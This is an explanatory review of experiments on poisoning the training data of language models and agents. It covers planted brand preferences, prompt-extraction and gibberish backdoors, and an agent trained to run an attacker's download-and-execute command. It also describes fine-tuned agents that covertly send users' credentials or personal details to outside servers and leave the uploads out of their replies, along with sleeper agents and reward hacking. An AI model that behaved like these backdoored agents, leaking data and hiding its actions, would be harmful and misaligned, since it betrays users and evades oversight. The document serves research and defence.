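Graf and colleagues then trained their own models to see what such comments could do. They wrote short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they used 40 exchanges as poison and held back 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. The researchers tested each model on two versions of an answer that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded which version the model assigned a higher probability.

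At a poison rate of 0.1%, the poisoned base models preferred the attacker's company about 19 percentage points more often than clean ones did. For the largest model, the rate of preference rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. The effect on that model was almost as large at a poison rate of 0.01%, and was still 11 points at 0.001%. The smallest model's preference shifted by only 3 points at the lowest rate, but it trained on a twentieth as much text, so its training data also contained far less poison in total.

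Most of the effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point shift, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. If the trend continues, planted preferences of this kind would barely show in a commercial assistant, which is much larger and goes through more post-training. A backdoor might last longer, but these runs had no triggers, so they didn't test that.

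The results above come from poison written as exchanges labelled "User" and "Assistant", which a developer could easily filter out. Without the labels, the same claims shifted the base models' preferences just as much, but after fine-tuning they had almost no effect on the two largest models (+0.1 and −0.3 points). An attacker who wants to change preferences therefore faces a trade-off, because the format that is hardest to filter also fades most. This trade-off may not apply to data theft, since plain prose worked better than sample conversations in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

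## Pretraining experiments on models that only write text

The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted needed no trigger. A backdoor does, and it too has to survive post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first experiment that followed poison from pretraining into a finished chatbot. (The lead author is not the Zhang who traced Poison Fountain's text.)

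The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, about 5% of the corpus for full-scale models of the same design. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million per model, and trained a separate set of models for each of four attacks. They assumed the attacker could only post text on the web, and so would not know how the developer's chatbot would mark the turns of a conversation. The poisoned documents therefore imitated the chat formats of five other models. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on examples of helpful and harmless answers, then applied direct preference optimisation.

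### Making a chatbot repeat its prompt

The attack closest to data theft was "context extraction". A company that builds a chatbot on a language model often puts confidential instructions, and sometimes private data, at the start of the model's input. The backdoor makes the model repeat that input when the trigger appears. In each poisoned document, a user's message ended with the trigger and the assistant repeated the message word for word. The test used different messages, so a model could succeed only by learning to copy whatever came before the trigger, including text that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the poisoned documents.

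Zhang and colleagues scored each reply by how much of the prompt it contained:

leakage = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the prompt

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose we count words instead of tokens, and the prompt is "Keep the code 4417 private and answer politely". The reply "The code is 4417" shares three of the eight words, so it scores 38%. The reply "Keep the code private and answer politely" scores 88%, although it omits the only secret. The score is a fair measure of how well a model copies, but a high average score doesn't guarantee that a thief who wants an access key will get that particular string.

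The researchers also assumed that an attacker could ask repeatedly, so they drew ten replies to each prompt and kept the highest score. A real attacker who didn't already know the prompt could not be certain which reply was best, though text that recurs across replies would be a good clue.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave unpoisoned models a handwritten request designed to make a chatbot reveal its prompt. After post-training, the smallest poisoned model leaked slightly less than its clean counterpart did under the handwritten request. The larger poisoned models leaked more than theirs, and the gap grew with the number of replies drawn. All five sizes had seen the same 100 million poisoned tokens, so the amount of poisoned data can't explain the difference. They suggest that more capable models may pick up such patterns more readily, although each size had only one training run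 with this attack.

The handwritten request is a demanding baseline for this attack because anyone who can type a trigger can type a request instead. For them, the backdoor only improves on a method that already works. Someone with no access to the conversation would gain much more from a backdoor, but this one would not help them because the reply appears on the user's screen.

### Which payloads survived post-training

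A second set of models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, which the researchers call a denial-of-service attack. They measured gibberish by its perplexity under a separate language model. If that model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

The researchers counted text as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which is the perplexity of a text whose tokens each had a 1% probability. After post-training, the trigger produced gibberish in up to 100% of replies. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' perplexity scores were indistinguishable from those of clean models.

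Some models were pretrained on data that included conversations favouring one product over another or stating wrong facts, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. These models, too, leaned towards the planted answers after post-training, although Graf and colleagues later found that planted preferences fade more in larger models.

The jailbreak attack failed. The poisoned training data showed an assistant complying with harmful requests that ended in the trigger, but after post-training the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more often than clean ones. Earlier "sleeper agent" experiments had found that safety training did not remove backdoors installed by fine-tuning. The trigger did often make the replies break down into nonsense. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight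 standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version.

Another possible reason is that post-training worked directly against this payload. The fine-tuning data paired many harmful requests with safe answers, but presumably had few examples that discouraged a model from repeating its prompt or writing gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues tested lower poison rates only for the gibberish attack, their most effective. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or a million tokens. The experiment doesn't show whether context extraction would work at these lower rates.

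That gap matters because an attacker may not be able to control 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. The researchers considered that share practical because someone who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia could control up to 0.27% of the corpus then used for OLMo models. In Olmo 3's corpus, the same edits would affect only about 0.004% of the documents.

### A replication that stopped before post-training

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, combined ten experiments in one training run to reduce computing costs. One experiment repeated the context-extraction and gibberish attacks, with a separate trigger for each, at poison rates of 0.1% and 0.01%. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens. The study also had an unusually good control, a clean model that started from the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the experimental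 changes.

The poisoned model leaked a much larger share of its prompts than the clean one when the trigger was present, but the two behaved alike without it. Prompt extraction worked even in a 179-million-parameter version, less than a third the size of the smallest model in the original experiment. Bordt and Pawelczyk generated the poison with the original team's code, so they tested whether the result carries over to a newer model design and a longer training run, but not whether differently written poison would work.

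They measured both attacks right after pretraining, so the replication supports the claim that pretraining can install these backdoors but doesn't show whether post-training removes them. The results also suggest that ordinary quality checks would miss the backdoors. The ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the training data, yet accuracy on a set of held-back benchmark questions was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the clean model.

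### A few hundred documents

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so a given share of poison was always the same number of documents. Their results therefore don't show whether success depends on the share or the number. The difference matters greatly to an attacker, who would need more poisoned documents as the corpus grows only if success depends on the share.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text. They tested each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with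 ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

The team tested the models on 300 passages, with and without the trigger. Text is visibly damaged when its perplexity rises by 50. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, although the largest had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

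The team tested nothing between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so 250 is not a precise threshold. In charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, the effect appears in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents and levels off after 200 to 300. The effect was weaker in the smallest model, where 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240, roughly half the increase in the larger models.

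In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more text. The extra clean text might have diluted the poison while the larger models learned more from each example, and these two effects could have cancelled out. The half- and double-length runs check for this by varying the amount of text while keeping model size fixed. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in each of those runs.

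But that comparison covers only a fourfold range, up to 40 tokens per parameter. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of Olmo 3's corpus would use about 185 tokens per parameter. The finding probably holds somewhat beyond the tested range, since the results varied so little within it, but no run tested a ratio as high as 185.

It is also unclear whether to count documents or tokens, since all the poisoned documents were made the same way and had similar lengths. At Zhang and colleagues' lowest dose, a rate of 0.0001% or 100,000 tokens, their gibberish attack had no clear effect. Their documents were probably only about 300 tokens each, which would make this dose over 300 documents. If only the number of documents mattered, that might have been enough for the attack to work. The two experiments agree better when doses are measured in tokens. Souly and colleagues failed with about 168,000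 tokens and succeeded with 420,000, while Zhang and colleagues failed with 100,000 and succeeded with a million. However, Zhang and colleagues tested after post-training, which may have erased a weak backdoor.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems, because their main difficulty is getting any text into a corpus. An attacker who could guarantee that one page is included could make that page longer.

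### Why the number could matter more than the share

Dilution weakens poison only if the clean text teaches the model something that conflicts with it. Suppose that each of *k* poisoned documents strengthens the link between trigger and payload by an amount *a*, and each of *N* clean documents weakens it by *b*. The final strength is then roughly

*ka* − *Nb*

A meaningless trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, so clean documents contain almost no examples of the trigger followed by normal text. If *b* is close to zero, the result depends on *k* and hardly at all on *N*. Real training is more complicated than a simple sum, but this explains how 250 documents could have the same effect in a corpus 20 times larger.

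A second experiment by Souly and colleagues is consistent with this. They taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. The model needed more poisoned samples when many were packed into the same training step. They attribute this to the model needing a certain number of successive adjustments, since samples in the same step share one.

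The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the payload and the training settings. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, changed the number needed from 20 to 90. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model to make hidden tool calls and also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset, but nothing below 750 examples worked. There is no reason to expect 250 documents to be enough for a more complicated payload.

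Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical account. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, after an attacker has shifted some of the points in a particular direction (the trigger) and changed their labels. If π is the share of poisoned points in one class and α is the size of the shift, the smallest shift that works follows one of two rules:

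- α ∝ π^(−1/2) if the model's internal features stay fixed during training
- α ∝ π^(−1/4) if the model learns its features from the data

An attacker who cuts the share of poisoned training data by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong if the model's features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times as strong if they are learned, as in modern networks. In experiments on synthetic data and three small image datasets, learned features also required a smaller increase in trigger strength than fixed ones.

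This makes a low share of poison less of an obstacle, but it does not predict a constant number of documents. The share of poison fell by a factor of 22 between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models. Under the second rule, the trigger would have needed to become about 2.2 times as strong, yet the team used the same phrase throughout. It's also unclear what trigger strength would mean for a phrase in text.

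General damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with varying shares of corrupted tokens and no backdoor. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately followed *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the share of corrupted tokens and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the stage of training. If backdoors depend on the number of poisoned documents and general damage depends on their share, then as corpora grow, the damage from a fixed amount of poison should become harder to notice while the backdoor keeps working.

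### How further training weakens a backdoor

Training on clean text weakens a backdoor somewhat. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor's success rate slowly declined from near 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had spread the poison, in ways they could not explain. So *b* in the formula is small but not zero, probably because clean text keeps changing weights that the backdoor also uses.

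Training aimed at the payload worked much faster. The team treated German replies as a stand-in for harmful ones and fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples in which a German question received an English answer. The success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first received ordinary instruction training. For the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

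These examples taught the model not to answer in German at all, so whoever wrote them did not need to know the trigger. By analogy, a developer who trained an agent never to send credentials to unfamiliar addresses might weaken a data-stealing backdoor without knowing it existed. But the developer would have to guess the right kind of payload, whereas the German examples matched the backdoor's payload exactly. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their main backdoor, which makes the model output gibberish, survives realistic post-training. The evidence that such a backdoor can survive comes from Zhang and colleagues' models, which went through a short, public version of post-training.

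### From gibberish to theft

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the 250-document result concerns gibberish output, not memory access or data theft, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading models. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. They chose gibberish because they could measure it in a base model during pretraining, while many other payloads show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

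Gibberish is also an unusually easy payload to produce, because any random string counts as success and the model doesn't have to remember a specific one. A data-stealing backdoor needs an exact destination address. Context extraction requires more accuracy than gibberish, but the model can copy the text from its input. None of the backdoors in these experiments required the model to recall an exact string from its weights, or to combine such a string with a secret from its input.

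None of these experiments involved a third party either. A model that repeats its prompt reveals it only to whoever is in the conversation. This leaks a secret if that person is an attacker, but then the attacker is already interacting with the model. If that person is the chatbot's owner, the prompt has not left the company.

Another limitation is that every backdoor in these experiments responded to a string that someone had to supply, such as a run of rare characters or an invented phrase. These strings are very rare in clean text, which is the most likely reason the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. The share may matter more if the trigger occurs naturally. Suppose 250 poisoned documents pair a company's name with the payload, while 10,000 ordinary pages mention the company and continue normally. A model that had only the name to go on would predict the payload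 with a probability of about 250 / 10,250, or 2.4%. A larger corpus would contain more ordinary mentions, so the attacker would need more poisoned documents to maintain that probability.

An attacker could avoid this by choosing something common in the victim's work but rare on the web, such as the folder paths that Hu and colleagues used. A company's name may appear on thousands of pages, but very few of them have it in a folder path in a request to an agent.

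## The pretraining experiment on an agent that runs commands

Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of three small models, turned the models into agents using only clean data, and counted how often the agents wrote a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's computer. None of the earlier pretraining experiments had tested whether the effects of poisoned data persisted after a model was turned into an agent.

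### From poisoned text to a working agent

The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. Each model read 100 billion tokens of web text from FineWeb, and in the main runs 0.1% of the tokens were poison. As in the chatbot experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the imagined attacker could only add documents to the corpus and didn't know the finished agent's conversation format.

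Every model then went through the same clean post-training. Each learned to follow instructions and write terminal commands from about 150,000 example answers. Preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers pushed it towards safer replies, and reinforcement learning on 200 short tasks rewarded commands that worked. Post-training the largest model took about 17 hours, compared with nine days for Olmo 3's reasoning model.

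The payload was one fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it immediately. People often install legitimate software with a command of this form, so only the address is wrong.

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two forms. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command, much like the documents Zhang and colleagues had used for chatbots. Declarations were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, that stated as fact that the trigger goes with the command. Declarations have no speaker labels or other marks of a chat that a filter could detect.

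The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of unusual punctuation marks, placed in a pasted chat message, log or ticket attached to an unrelated task. The other was any ordinary folder path containing "anthropic" (several of the researchers work at Anthropic), which appeared in the user's own request. The paths used in testing were invented, and none had appeared in the poisoned training data.

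### Results by model size and training stage

The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 triggered requests, 32 times each. They counted a reply as a success if it contained the attacker's command. With declarations at a poison rate of 0.1%, the finished agents did as follows:

| Trigger | Parameters | Success on one try | Success within 32 tries | Range over three training runs (32 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
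| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

For the ordinary path, the single-try rate is more alarming than the 32-try figures the paper leads with. A user who made one such request to the largest agent would get the attacker's command about half the time.

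As with the rare string, success was uneven across requests. The 1.7-billion-parameter agents succeeded on 10.9% of single tries and on 51.9% of requests within 32 tries. If every try had the same 10.9% chance, they would have succeeded on about 97% of requests within 32 tries. Some of the gap comes from differences between training runs, whose single-try success rates ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%.

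Demonstrations hardly worked. In the largest finished agents they reached 3.2% within 32 tries for the ordinary path and 0.0% for the rare string.

Clean fine-tuning unexpectedly made the backdoor more effective. With declarations and the ordinary path, the largest models averaged 30.2% within 32 tries straight after pretraining, though one run reached 85.0% and two were below 5%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare string, the figures at the same four stages were 0.4%, 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model can't yet use the agent's conversation format, so whatever it has learned about the trigger doesn't show until fine-tuning teaches it to answer requests with commands.

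A developer who tested only the base model could easily have missed this backdoor. General quality tests would not have revealed it either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

### Clean controls and a missing comparison

Hu and colleagues also trained one unpoisoned model of each size. None of these models wrote the attacker's command, with or without a trigger, so the poisoned models must have learned it from the poisoned data.

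The poisoned agents never wrote the command in response to 300 ordinary terminal tasks. For the rare string, the team ran a closer check by repeating the test requests with a harmless identifier in place of the trigger. The command then appeared in at most 0.06% of replies, so the rare-string backdoor, though weak, does depend on its trigger.

The evidence for the ordinary path is less complete. Its test requests all asked for help setting something up, and the paper's printed example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a sensible response to such a request, so the agent only had to supply the wrong address. For the rare string, the team removed every task that involved downloading or installing, because such tasks might set off the command by themselves. The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore be due as much to the requests as to the triggers.

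It is also unclear how much the company's name mattered. The paper reports no test in which the path-poisoned agents received setup requests with another company's path or no path. The agents responded to new "anthropic" paths about as often as to paths from the poison (92.0% and 92.2% after supervised fine-tuning). Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the general pattern. But the rates would also match if the path made little difference and any setup request could produce the command.

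If any setup request triggers the command, the attack exposes many more users than if the request must include the company's name, but the developer's own tests are also much more likely to reveal the command.

### From a command to a leak

The experiment measured only the text of the agents' replies, which a program searched for the attacker's command. No agent had a password to steal or a server to send it to. A language model judged a sample of the replies and rated 98.5% of the ordinary-path commands and 93.7% of the rare-string commands as likely to work if pasted into a terminal.

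On a real machine, a working command of this kind could do much more than leak one password, because the script would run with the agent's permissions. But since the script would do the stealing, the experiment provides no evidence about whether pretraining can teach a model itself to put a secret into a network request.

Of the six links, the study tests whether the model learns the rule (link 2) and whether the rule survives post-training (link 3). It assumes that the documents reach the corpus. It shows that an ordinary request can contain the trigger, but not how often real requests do, because the researchers put a path in every one. The tests did not involve the permissions and network rules that determine whether a machine would block the script.

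The result for link 3 also comes from a single post-training recipe. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning erased some backdoors that had been fine-tuned into agents, weakened others and left others intact. Hu and colleagues' recipe also had no midtraining, and they don't know how midtraining would affect the backdoor. The recipe didn't include training aimed at the payload either, and that kind of training almost removed Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor.

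### Why stated facts may outlast demonstrations

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, while declarations teach a belief about what a situation requires. Clean post-training replaces the way of responding but not the belief, which the agent then applies in a format absent from the poisoned data.

Some earlier work suggests the same. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues (a different Hu), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored. The documents contained no examples of this behaviour, but training on them could make models do it more or less often. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values between pretraining and fine-tuning. Two models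 with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that training on synthetic documents often, though not always, gives a model something like a genuine belief in a planted fact. Documents worked best when they agreed with one another and stated the fact directly. Realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the source played only a secondary role. This helps an attacker, who can easily repeat one rule in many anonymous documents but would struggle to make them look authoritative.

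Jose and Stastny (2026) found a limit to this explanation in *Shallow Beliefs*, when they tried to break an existing association. Models that learn to cheat on training tasks can start to misbehave much more widely. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny added documents to midtraining that described this kind of cheating as acceptable. The models spoke more favourably of cheating, but still became broadly misaligned after they learned to cheat. Documents could predictably steer later training when they added a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an old one.

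This could explain why the plain-prose claims in Graf and colleagues' experiment faded while Hu and colleagues' declarations lasted. The web contains plenty of opinions about Citroën and Renault, but hardly any text about what an agent should do with an invented folder. However, a capable model has been trained on many warnings against running scripts from unknown addresses, and a planted rule with that payload would have to compete with them.

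The demonstrations' success rate was already between 0.0% and 0.3% straight after pretraining, so Hu and colleagues' results don't show that post-training erased them. The models may never have connected the invented conversations with the format used in the tests. Declarations and demonstrations each covered 10,000 topics, but the team wrote declarations in 50 styles and demonstrations in 20. Some of the declarations' advantage may therefore come from this variety and not from stating the rule as a fact.

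### How many documents each payload needs

At a poison rate of 0.1%, 100 million of the 100 billion tokens were poisoned. The declarations averaged about 200 tokens, so this was about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. The ratio in tokens is smaller, about 240 to one, because the gibberish documents were more than eight times as long.

The team also tried much smaller amounts, with one training run for each setting. The table sets these beside the earlier experiments.

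| Payload | Poisoned text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, tested before post-training (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | Worked at every model size |
| Gibberish, tested after post-training (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 million tokens | Clear effect |
| Fixed command, ordinary path (Hu and colleagues) | 250 documents, 50,000 tokens | 0.0% at every model size |
| Fixed command, rare string, 4 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 documents, 500,000 tokens | 1.4% within 32 tries |
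| Fixed command, rare string, 4 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 50,000 documents, 10 million tokens | 0.8% within 32 tries |
| Fixed command, ordinary path, 4 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens | 92.7% within 32 tries |

Poisoning with 250 documents worked for the gibberish attack but not for this payload. That failure is limited evidence, because 250 declarations contain only an eighth as much text as 250 of the gibberish documents. The run with 2,500 declarations is a fairer comparison, since it used slightly more poisoned text than the successful gibberish attack. In that run, the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 tries for 14 of 1,000 requests, and in about 0.07% of individual replies. It never did so without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably present, but one run with so few successes can't give a reliable rate.

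The 1.4% figure also comes from the rare-string trigger, which an attacker has to supply. With the ordinary path as the trigger, 2,500 documents produced no backdoor behavior in the finished 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter agents, and the team did not try that amount on the largest model. They tested no amount between 2,500 and 500,000 documents with this trigger, so the minimum number needed for the study's most worrying result is unknown.

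Chance seems to play a large part in these results. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 documents about the rare string reached 20.8% within 32 tries. Three models of the same size trained on ten times as much poison averaged 4.0%, and the best reached 9.4%. The run with less poison also used less clean text, 40 billion tokens, but its poison rate was still only a quarter of theirs.

Getting 500,000 documents into a corpus through comment sections would take a huge effort. If 0.13% of attempts on random pages succeed, as Graf and colleagues' measurements imply, the attacker would need about 385 million attempts (500,000 / 0.0013). Skipping pages without comment sections would reduce this to about 12.6 million posted comments. But those comments were only a quarter as long as a declaration, so matching the amount of text would take around 50 million of them, enough to put one on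 more than two-thirds of the pages with comment sections in a monthly crawl.

Each declaration was also a complete document about the rule, whereas a comment sits beneath an article on something else. No experiment has tested whether a model would learn the rule as well from comments. An attacker could instead publish whole pages on their own websites or in code repositories, where the 0.13% would not apply and the cost might be much lower. However, a developer would have a good chance of noticing half a million documents containing the same address.

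These estimates assume that the number of poisoned documents matters, as it did for gibberish, rather than their share of the corpus. If the share matters, poisoning 0.1% of Olmo 3's corpus would take about 30 million declarations, which would make the comment route infeasible. Hu and colleagues' smaller runs don't show which one matters, because they changed model size, the amount of clean text and the share of poison together.

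An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data needs far less data than one who poisons pretraining. The hidden tool-call backdoor in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 examples and, once installed, fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

In the main runs with declarations, average success after post-training rose with each increase in model size, for both triggers. All three sizes were trained on the same number of poisoned documents and the same amount of clean text, so neither can explain the rise. Hu and colleagues think larger models are better at keeping a rarely seen association through later training, and they expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested.

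The rise is clearest for the ordinary path, where the lowest result at 4 billion parameters (87.9%) was above the highest at 1.7 billion (83.5%). For the rare string, the ranges overlap heavily. In the runs with 50,000 documents, the figure fell from 20.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.8% at 4 billion, although the larger model was also trained on more clean text.

Other pretraining studies disagree about the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents to make models of different sizes produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found that prompt extraction increased with model size, but they saw no clear pattern for their other attacks and called the effect of size an open question. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of the planted preferences from larger models.

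The model sizes in Graf and colleagues' study overlap with those in Hu and colleagues', so size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The tasks were also very different. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two ready-made answers, which works even with a tiny model, while Hu and colleagues' agents had to write a whole command with the exact address. Some of the rise with size may occur only because larger models are better at writing commands and recalling exact strings. If so, that part of the rise should level off once models can do both reliably.

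Leading models are far larger than 4 billion parameters and have much more post-training. A more capable model might learn the planted rule from fewer documents, but it might also be more likely to notice that a command downloads an unknown program and refuse to run it. Hu and colleagues' agents were too limited to test the second possibility. On a standard set of terminal tasks, the largest ones wrote exactly the expected command only 11.5% of the time.

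## Fine-tuning experiments in which the deployment itself sets off the leak

Hu and colleagues' agents learned to run an attacker's script that would have stolen the data. In several fine-tuning experiments, the model itself collects private data and writes the request that sends it out. Some of these models need no attacker at run time, because the trigger is a date, a long conversation or the presence of a tool. But in most of these studies the attacker runs the training and publishes the model, which someone who only posts text on the web can't do.

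### Triggers in a web page or a user's question

Some triggers are text that someone has to put in front of the agent. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues tested such triggers on customer-service agents that call a shop's tools and on agents that browse websites. They fine-tuned open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on records of agents doing these tasks. In the poisoned records, a harmless-looking line appears in a tool's output or in a hidden part of a web page, and the agent then sends the user's details or goal to an outside server.

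The customer-service agent leaked in 97% of triggered tasks after training on 100 poisoned records and about 4,000 clean ones. With 80 poisoned records it leaked in 1% of tasks, and with 40 it never did.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no access to the training data. Developers often let a strong model attempt many tasks and then train a smaller one on records of those attempts. If the attacker controls a page or tool that the strong model uses, they can plant instructions there. If the strong model obeys them, the record of that attempt may become a training example for the smaller model. Smaller models trained this way obeyed the planted instructions in 100% of customer-service tasks and 92% of browsing tasks, compared with 17% and 41% without such training.

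Of the fine-tuning studies, this one comes closest to testing an attack by an outsider who only publishes text. But the planted instructions have to appear again after deployment, so the training makes the model unusually vulnerable to one prompt injection. An agent that reads only trusted content would not encounter those instructions and so would not leak.

The browsing agent learned some triggers much more easily than others. When 5% of the records were poisoned, a 100-token trigger in ordinary language worked in 98.2% of tasks, while a string of random identifiers of the same length worked in 8.4%. The tasks were the same for both triggers, unlike in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so the wording itself seems to matter.

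A user can also supply the trigger without knowing it. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), Zhang and Pei describe an attack they call Back-Reveal. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, to respond to one to five ordinary words from a particular field, such as "OBS", a program for streaming video, or "donepezil", a dementia drug. When the words appear anywhere in a question, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a search.

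With 2,500 training examples for each combination of words, the leak occurred in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered questions. Rates were higher for longer combinations and larger models. An attacker could choose words that suit a particular group of victims and advertise the model to them, for instance as an assistant for people caring for someone with dementia.

This is much closer to a complete theft than Hu and colleagues' fixed command, because the model had to copy details it had never seen into a request to an address it had memorised. The tests used invented users and a closed-off network. The attacker's server could also reply with text that leads the user to reveal more, though this requires input from the attacker after the first leak. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns would yield about 7.8 of ten personal details, but they calculated this from separate success rates and assumed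 a user who always cooperates.

### Dates and future events

A date can trigger a backdoor without any action by the user or an attacker. Researchers had already used time as a trigger in 2024. Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agent" models that produced harmful text if the prompt stated a certain year. Price and colleagues used news headlines from after the model's training data ended, so that the backdoor would stay inactive until those later events had happened.

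Future events make good triggers because clean training data can't contain them, so little in that data contradicts the backdoor. However, someone who poisons pretraining data doesn't know future headlines. They would have to teach the model to recognise any news from after its training, whereas they could easily specify a future year in advance.

Later designs have made timing triggers more elaborate. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes one that waits for a period after the model encounters its trigger, and another that carries hidden information between separate conversations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its detection method on a backdoored model released by Price and colleagues, though that model responds to a fixed marker and not to future events.

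The strongest result with a date as the trigger comes from *SilentCall*, in which researchers at the company Armada fine-tuned open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands, and made two copies of each. One copy gave a year before 2026 in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. The other gave the year as 2026 and added a command that uploads the user's credentials. The copies were otherwise identical, including the assistant's final reply, which never mentioned the upload.

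The finished models ran the extra upload command in at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered requests, and none of their replies mentioned it. They learned this omission in training, since a model without that training mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies when the researchers gave it the same command and result. In 95% to 97% of cases, the upload ran alongside the command the user needed, so the task still seemed to go normally. A model trained only on the clean copies never uploaded anything.

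To find out how many poisoned conversations the attack needs, the team then trained the smaller model 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered requests. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even when those made up about half the training data, and successful installation became common only at about 1,000.

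Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. Four runs with the same data had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training loss (a measure of prediction error) was almost identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which model was dangerous.

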